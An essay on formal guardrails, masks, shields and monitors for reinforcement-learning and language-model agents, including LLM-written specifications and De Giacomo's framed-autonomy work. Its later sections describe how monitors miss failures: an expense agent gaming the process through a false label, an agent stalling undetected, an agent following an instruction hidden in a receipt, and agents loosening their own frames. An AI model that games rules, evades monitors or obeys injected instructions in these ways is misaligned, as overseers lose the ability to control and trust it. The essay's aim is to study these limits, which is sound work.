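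In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) built a restraining bolt that uses image classifiers to estimate the probability of each fluent. The bolt treats a fluent as true if its probability is at least 0.5, but deducts some reward if the probability is 0.9 or lower. They inspected the agent's behaviour in a 6×6 grid and judged that it followed all four rules they tried. One rule let it visit either of two corners. The classifier for one corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent went to the other. But in Breakout, the agent had not learned to clear the left column after 2.8 million frames.

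The deduction steers the agent towards situations that the bolt can recognise with confidence. It does nothing about confident mistakes, such as assigning a 95% probability that a twelve-year-old is an adult.

Most research on temporal logic in reinforcement learning still assumes that the system reads its symbols perfectly, as Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) note in *DeepDFA*. Their system tracks the probability that the automaton is in each state. If the probability of "broken" is zero and the robot then serves beer to a guest who has a 30% chance of being a minor, that probability rises to 30%. The calculation is differentiable, so the system can also learn to read the symbols from the rewards of past episodes.

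In one example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world knows that it must collect a pickaxe and a gem, go to the door and avoid lava, but has to learn from rewards what each of these looks like. This removes the need for a perfect detector, but an agent that learns to recognise lava from the penalty for touching it has to touch some first. Such mistakes are acceptable in a simulator, but not when a robot is learning which guests are children.

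### When no safe action remains

The guarantee for masks assumes that at least one action is always available. Someone has to ensure this, and it is easy to get wrong.

Varricchione and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither empty nor overflow. To protect the valve, the agent must keep it open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. An open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres per second. The mask therefore lets the agent open the valve only at 93 litres or below, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99. A shield would calculate this limit from a model, but a mask's designer has to work it out by hand.

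Taken literally, the published formulas can leave the agent with no permitted action if it can only open or close the valve. If it opens the valve at 93 litres, the level may be 95 a second later. The agent cannot keep the valve open, because 95 is above the limit, and it cannot close it, because three seconds have not passed. The limit of 93 should apply only when the valve goes from closed to open, with a separate limit for keeping it open after the three seconds. A shield with an accurate model avoids such states by looking ahead.

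An agent can also get stuck while it still has permitted actions. If the party robot picks up a beer when only children still need drinks, and it cannot put the beer down, it can keep moving around without breaking a rule but cannot finish its task. The mask does not prevent this, so the robot can learn to pick up a coke instead only from the reward it loses.

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) address dead ends without a model of the environment. Their software first finds the automaton states from which the agent can no longer complete the task. A neural network then learns to predict whether an action will ever lead to a safety violation, and the agent picks the most rewarding action among those the network predicts are safe. They used the method to control a real robot arm in a cluttered, cabinet-like space. Unlike a shield, the network learns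 from experience, so its predictions can be wrong, especially early in training.

### Rules that the fluents cannot express

A bolt can enforce a rule only if its fluents cover everything the rule mentions. Each fluent is either true or false, so for a rule about distance or weight, a programmer must write code that turns the measurement into a fluent. The formula may then look clear even though the programmer made the important decisions in that code.

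Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, put the measurements into the formula itself. For example, a warehouse robot may have to come within distance r of an object at (x₀, y₀) that has the identifier H123 and weighs less than 10:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = H123 ∧ weight < 10.

A general-purpose solver checks at each step whether this is true, so nobody has to write separate code for each condition. To keep the problem manageable, Olivieri and colleagues exclude formulas that directly compare a variable's value at one step with its value at the next. A rule that the robot must never speed up would therefore need an extra variable for its previous speed.

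The agent rarely receives rewards for such precise goals, so the researchers also changed how it learns. It replays old attempts as if it had been at a different stage of the task, or had been aiming for the place where it ended up. On one of the harder tasks in a simulated car park, only the two techniques together succeeded. The formulas still serve only as rewards, and Olivieri and colleagues leave safety constraints to future work.

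More expressive formulas do not help when nobody can write the rule down. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), who also proposed the original bolt, address this case in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*. They derive a logical specification from an expert's runs, build it into a bolt, and use the bolt to train another agent to imitate the expert. The expert, the learner and the bolt can all represent the world differently, and nobody has to translate between them.

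In the experiments reported in WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the researchers started with a known formula, recorded the fluents while playing a simplified version of each game, and used the formula to label the runs as good or bad. None of the rules was hard to write down, so the experiments show only how well a bolt can pass on a rule that somebody has already written. Because the recordings contained only fluents, a bolt learned this way could not pick up a rule about anything else, such as not embarrassing a guest.

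## Why does he tie trust to white-box models, and does this extend to language-model agents?

A mask can stop the party robot from serving wine to a child, but it doesn't explain why the robot went to the corner table first, because a trained network made that choice and the mask only limited its options. The white-box system De Giacomo envisaged in his IJCAI abstract would explain its actions using the same model it used to choose them.

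The lab robot shows how that would work. If its supervisor asks why it is washing again, the solver's results show that entering dirty leads to the state Broken. If the supervisor asks whether it could ever enter dirty, a model checker can search every run the model allows. If the supervisor asks what it would do with a better washer, the solver can compute a new strategy under that assumption. A language model will answer the same questions in fluent English, but it writes each answer as new text, which may not match what led to the action.

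An explicit model can still be hard to read. People misread even short temporal formulas, so most supervisors would need the answers in plain language or as example runs.

### Generative AI as the writer of the model

De Giacomo objected to generative AI in safety-critical systems because it is a black box. The CORDIS article adds that nobody knows whether the AI's decisions are correct for the task. These are separate objections, because people can often check an answer without knowing how it was produced. The article also notes that medicine has widely adopted generative AI, so opacity has not kept it out of every field where mistakes do harm.

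De Giacomo's team plans to use generative AI to write the model and synthesis to compute the behaviour, and other researchers have tested similar approaches.

The most encouraging result comes from *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026). Its language-model agent reads a description of a task and writes a model of it in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A conventional planner then finds the plan. This method produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with 74.5% when the same language model planned directly. The agent could test its PDDL model with a syntax checker and the planner, and could have a second language model check the plan for mistakes. Without the second language model, the success rate fell to 68.9%, below that of direct planning.

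In nine of the 11 failures, the planner found a plan that then failed in the simulator. An error in converting plans to the simulator's format may explain one or two of these. But a common mistake on one set of problems was to let a robot pull a ring from under another ring. If the written model omits the stacking rule, a plan that does this is valid under the model even though it can't be carried out.

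Automatic checks can miss such errors. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a correct description of the available actions and asked it to write only the objects, starting state and goal. When the model had seen one example, 73% of its results on problems with time or quantities passed every check, but only 7% matched the reference file. Two files can describe the same task in different ways, so a mismatch is not always an error, and the researchers compared 24 results with the original text by hand. The language model used as a critic agreed with them on only 13, and three of the 12 files it accepted were wrong. Most of these tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now dated model, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

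Temporal logic poses similar problems. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 real software requirements, five times each. Average accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was

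G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that an automatic mode is on and p means that the override is permitted. The formula permits the override when neither condition holds, but places no limit on it when one does. The missing half is G((e ∨ h) → X ¬p). Only 17% of the answers for this requirement were right. Generating several candidates helps, but somebody who understands temporal logic may then have to choose among them.

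Language models translate instructions into formal language better when the task is narrower. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models translated video-game testers' goals with more than 92% accuracy, and the best reached 96%. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replaced free text generation with questions that have fixed answers, so a robot with little computing power can do the translation itself. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned written policies into formal rules for another language-model agent. The agent complied with the policies in every case and scored 42.11% for utility, the same results as with hand-written rules. But the retail tasks were benign, so there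 was probably little for the rules to prevent.

### When the black box does the synthesis

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reverses De Giacomo's division of labour by having a language model write a circuit from a temporal-logic specification and a model checker try to prove that the circuit satisfies it. If the proof fails, the checker returns a run that breaks the specification, and the language model tries again. With up to two repairs, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. The winning conventional tool had solved 1,297. For problems with no solution, the language model had to write a strategy for the environment that proves none exists.

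The proof is as strong as one from a synthesis tool, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the circuit. Opaque AI can even write a white-box circuit. One example, which waits for 27 clients to finish, takes fewer than twenty lines of ordinary hardware code. This undercuts the idea that opaque AI has to stay out of the step that computes behaviour. But it supports De Giacomo's demand for an explicit specification, because the model checker needs one to check the circuit against.

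The same researchers also started from 57 hand-written English descriptions of hard problems. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a formal specification and then a circuit. On average over three runs, 33.7 circuits satisfied the model's own specification, but only 25.7 of those also satisfied the reference specification. Roughly one proof in four therefore covered a circuit that did not pass against the reference, though some of these circuits may reflect fair readings of an ambiguous description. When the model wrote the circuit straight from English, 31.7 circuits satisfied the reference, slightly more than the 30 with the formal step. Writing a specification first therefore did not improve accuracy, but it does give engineers something to inspect and correct.

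Language models can evidently draft specifications and planning models, but somebody has to check the drafts before relying on a proof based on them. De Giacomo's example is harder than these tests, which all start from text. A generated model of a room could omit a glass door, and no written description would reveal the omission.

### Framed autonomy

A solver's strategy settles every choice in advance, leaving the agent little freedom. De Giacomo (2023) described an alternative in his Oxford talk *Towards framed autonomy*. A system with framed autonomy has "maximally permissive freedom within the boundaries of its current 'frame'". The term comes from an earlier manifesto he co-wrote on AI in business processes.

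The talk linked this idea to the whole set of winning strategies. For example, once the lab robot is clean and outside, it can guarantee delivery whether it enters now or washes once more, so a frame should allow both. However, a robot that always chooses another wash never delivers, even though delivery remains possible after each wash. For a goal that the robot must eventually reach, the frame therefore has to rule out whole strategies as well as single moves. This is the main difference from a shield, which works one step at a time.

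In *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani et al., March 2026), De Giacomo and 17 co-authors applied the idea to organisations that use language-model agents. They warn that such agents may break compliance rules or disregard social norms, and that their behaviour is hard to test and debug. Their manifesto calls for agents that can stay within a frame, explain their behaviour, turn conversations into actions, and modify themselves as conditions change.

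A frame in this sense mainly states what an agent must or must not do. For example, a university could tell an agent to reject late assignments, record the student's details and send an email, in that order. Or it could forbid the agent from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The second instruction lets the agent choose whether to send the email or update the records first.

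The manifesto is a research agenda with no experiments. It weakens the white-box requirement by deliberately leaving open how an agent reasons, so a language model may make the decisions. The agent must still explain itself, but Calvanese and colleagues list causally sound explanations among the unsolved problems. An agent that decides with a language model and then describes its reasons lacks the link between action and explanation that De Giacomo wanted in 2019.

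Two of the manifesto's other proposals are also in tension with firm limits. Calvanese and colleagues want agents to learn which parts of a frame they might "deprioritize" without violating safety or policy. They also want successful short-term adaptations to become permanent changes to the process, and hence to the agent's frame. An agent could then help to change its own limits. They recognise that people must govern such changes, but they don't specify when a person has to approve them.

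### An expense claim that obeys every rule

De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) express framed autonomy mathematically in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*. Their example is a travel-expense process with three agents. A traveller submits a claim and labels it "customer-facing" or "internal". An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims and can approve a claim, deny it or ask for a new submission. A manager approves or denies internal claims.

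Each agent has a goal. The traveller wants approval. The handler wants to approve well-documented claims and deny or return the others. The manager only has to make sure there is a decision, because the designers trust the manager's judgement.

A *guardrail* is the set of strategies that an agent may use. For agent i with goal Gᵢ, the strictest version is

ENFᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ) = {σᵢ : play(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, σₑ) ∈ Gᵢ for all σ₋ᵢ ∈ Σ₋ᵢ and all permitted σₑ}.

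Here σᵢ is the agent's strategy, σ₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies, Σ₋ᵢ is the set they may choose from, and σₑ is the environment's behaviour under the process rules. "Play" is the resulting run. The guardrail contains every strategy that reaches the goal whatever the other agents do within their limits. If no strategy can guarantee that, the agent may use best-effort strategies instead.

The paper considers three settings:

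| Setting | How agents choose | What happens to claims |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | One controller picks everyone's strategy | In one solution, well-documented claims go to the handler and the rest to the manager, who approves them all |
| Explicit assumptions | Each agent relies on stated assumptions about the others | If the traveller assumes that the manager denies everything, it always chooses "customer-facing" |
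| Implicit assumptions | Each agent assumes that the others do their best for their own goals | Well-documented claims go to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager |

None of these outcomes depends on what kind of trip it was. If a traveller with good receipts for an internal trip labels it honestly, the claim goes to the manager, who may refuse it. The traveller can instead label the trip "customer-facing", which sends the claim to the handler, whose goal is to approve it, and get the money. Every step satisfies the 18 formulas that define the process, because they specify what follows each label but don't refer to the trip's true purpose.

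With implicit assumptions, the guardrail even excludes the honest label in this case, because the handler will certainly approve the claim and the manager may not, which makes the honest label the worse strategy. A monitor built from this guardrail would flag a traveller who truthfully marked a well-documented internal trip as internal. To prevent this, the organisation would need a fluent c for "this was a customer trip", and rules such as G(customer_facing → c) and G(internal → ¬c). It would also need evidence for c, perhaps from a calendar, and that evidence could be wrong.

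De Giacomo and colleagues add that a traveller with poor receipts would choose the internal route, because the handler would deny the claim. This doesn't follow from the goals as written, since returning the claim satisfies the handler's goal just as well as denying it.

### What can a computer check?

The paper analyses four problems:

- Realisability asks whether any strategy can guarantee the goals.
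- Synthesis computes such a strategy, or a best-effort one.
- Model checking asks whether every run that the guardrails allow has some further property, such as ending in approval.
- Guardrailing watches a run and detects when an agent makes a move that no permitted strategy would make.

All four are 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the process rules and goals, like LTLf synthesis. With implicit assumptions, there is no need to test for realisability, because best-effort strategies always exist. Model checking and guardrailing are only PSPACE-complete in the size of the extra property, so the memory they need grows polynomially with it. Once the monitor is built, checking a run takes time proportional to the run's length. De Giacomo and colleagues cite the practical success of LTLf solvers as a reason for optimism, but they have not implemented their own methods.

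The monitor identifies the agent responsible and the move that broke the guardrail. This would help an organisation decide who is accountable, though checking a payment before it is made is more useful than raising an alarm afterwards.

Some failures would never raise an alarm. The handler's goal is for a well-documented claim to be approved *eventually*, and the process always lets an agent do nothing. A handler that has ignored a claim for a year can still approve it tomorrow, so its behaviour still fits a permitted strategy. The organisation would have to add a deadline to catch this kind of delay.

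### What the frame leaves out

De Giacomo and colleagues' framework works with any kind of agent, including people. It is practical for language-model agents because nobody has to understand the network to see that the agent skipped an approval. Organisations already manage employees in much the same way. However, only the frame is a white box, so people can see that an agent broke a rule but not why. The guarantees can therefore extend to language-model agents, at least for rules that software can check, but they do not provide the understanding that De Giacomo asked for in 2019.

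Interpretability research offers another route to that understanding by studying what the parts of a trained network compute. By 2026 researchers could say what many individual neurons in language models do, so "black box" is a matter of degree. But a list of what neurons do would not show whether an expense agent will ever mislabel a claim. That question concerns all the agent's possible runs, and model checking answers such questions for an explicit model. Interpretability might still reveal something that a frame cannot, such as an agent representing a trip as internal while labelling it "customer-facing". Calvanese and colleagues argue that explaining the AI model is not enough in any case, because people also need to know the context, the agent's frame and how its actions caused one another.

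The formal results also assume that every agent sees the whole history (perfect information). A real expense handler sees a scanned receipt and may not know it is forged. If it approves the claim, the monitor could attribute a guardrail violation to it even though it had no way of complying. Calvanese and colleagues acknowledge that agents in an organisation may see only part of what the others do. Extending the guarantees to such agents would require new results.

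Finally, the outcome depends on which goals the designers choose. The traveller in the example games the process because its designers gave it the goal "get approval". It would gain nothing from the false label if its goal were "get approval for a correctly labelled claim". An agent may also fail to pursue the goal it was assigned. A language-model agent might misread its instructions, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a receipt. With implicit assumptions, every other agent's strategy depends on the belief that this agent is doing its best for its assigned goal, so one such failure can undermine all of those strategies.

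This is the problem behind De Giacomo's 2021 question about obedient and rebellious agents. His slides referred to a 2020 paper with Yves Lespérance on how agents form goals by interacting with others. The 2026 framework treats each agent's goal as given and doesn't address the question. A guardrail can catch a rebellious agent when it makes a forbidden move, but not while it pursues its own aims through permitted moves.
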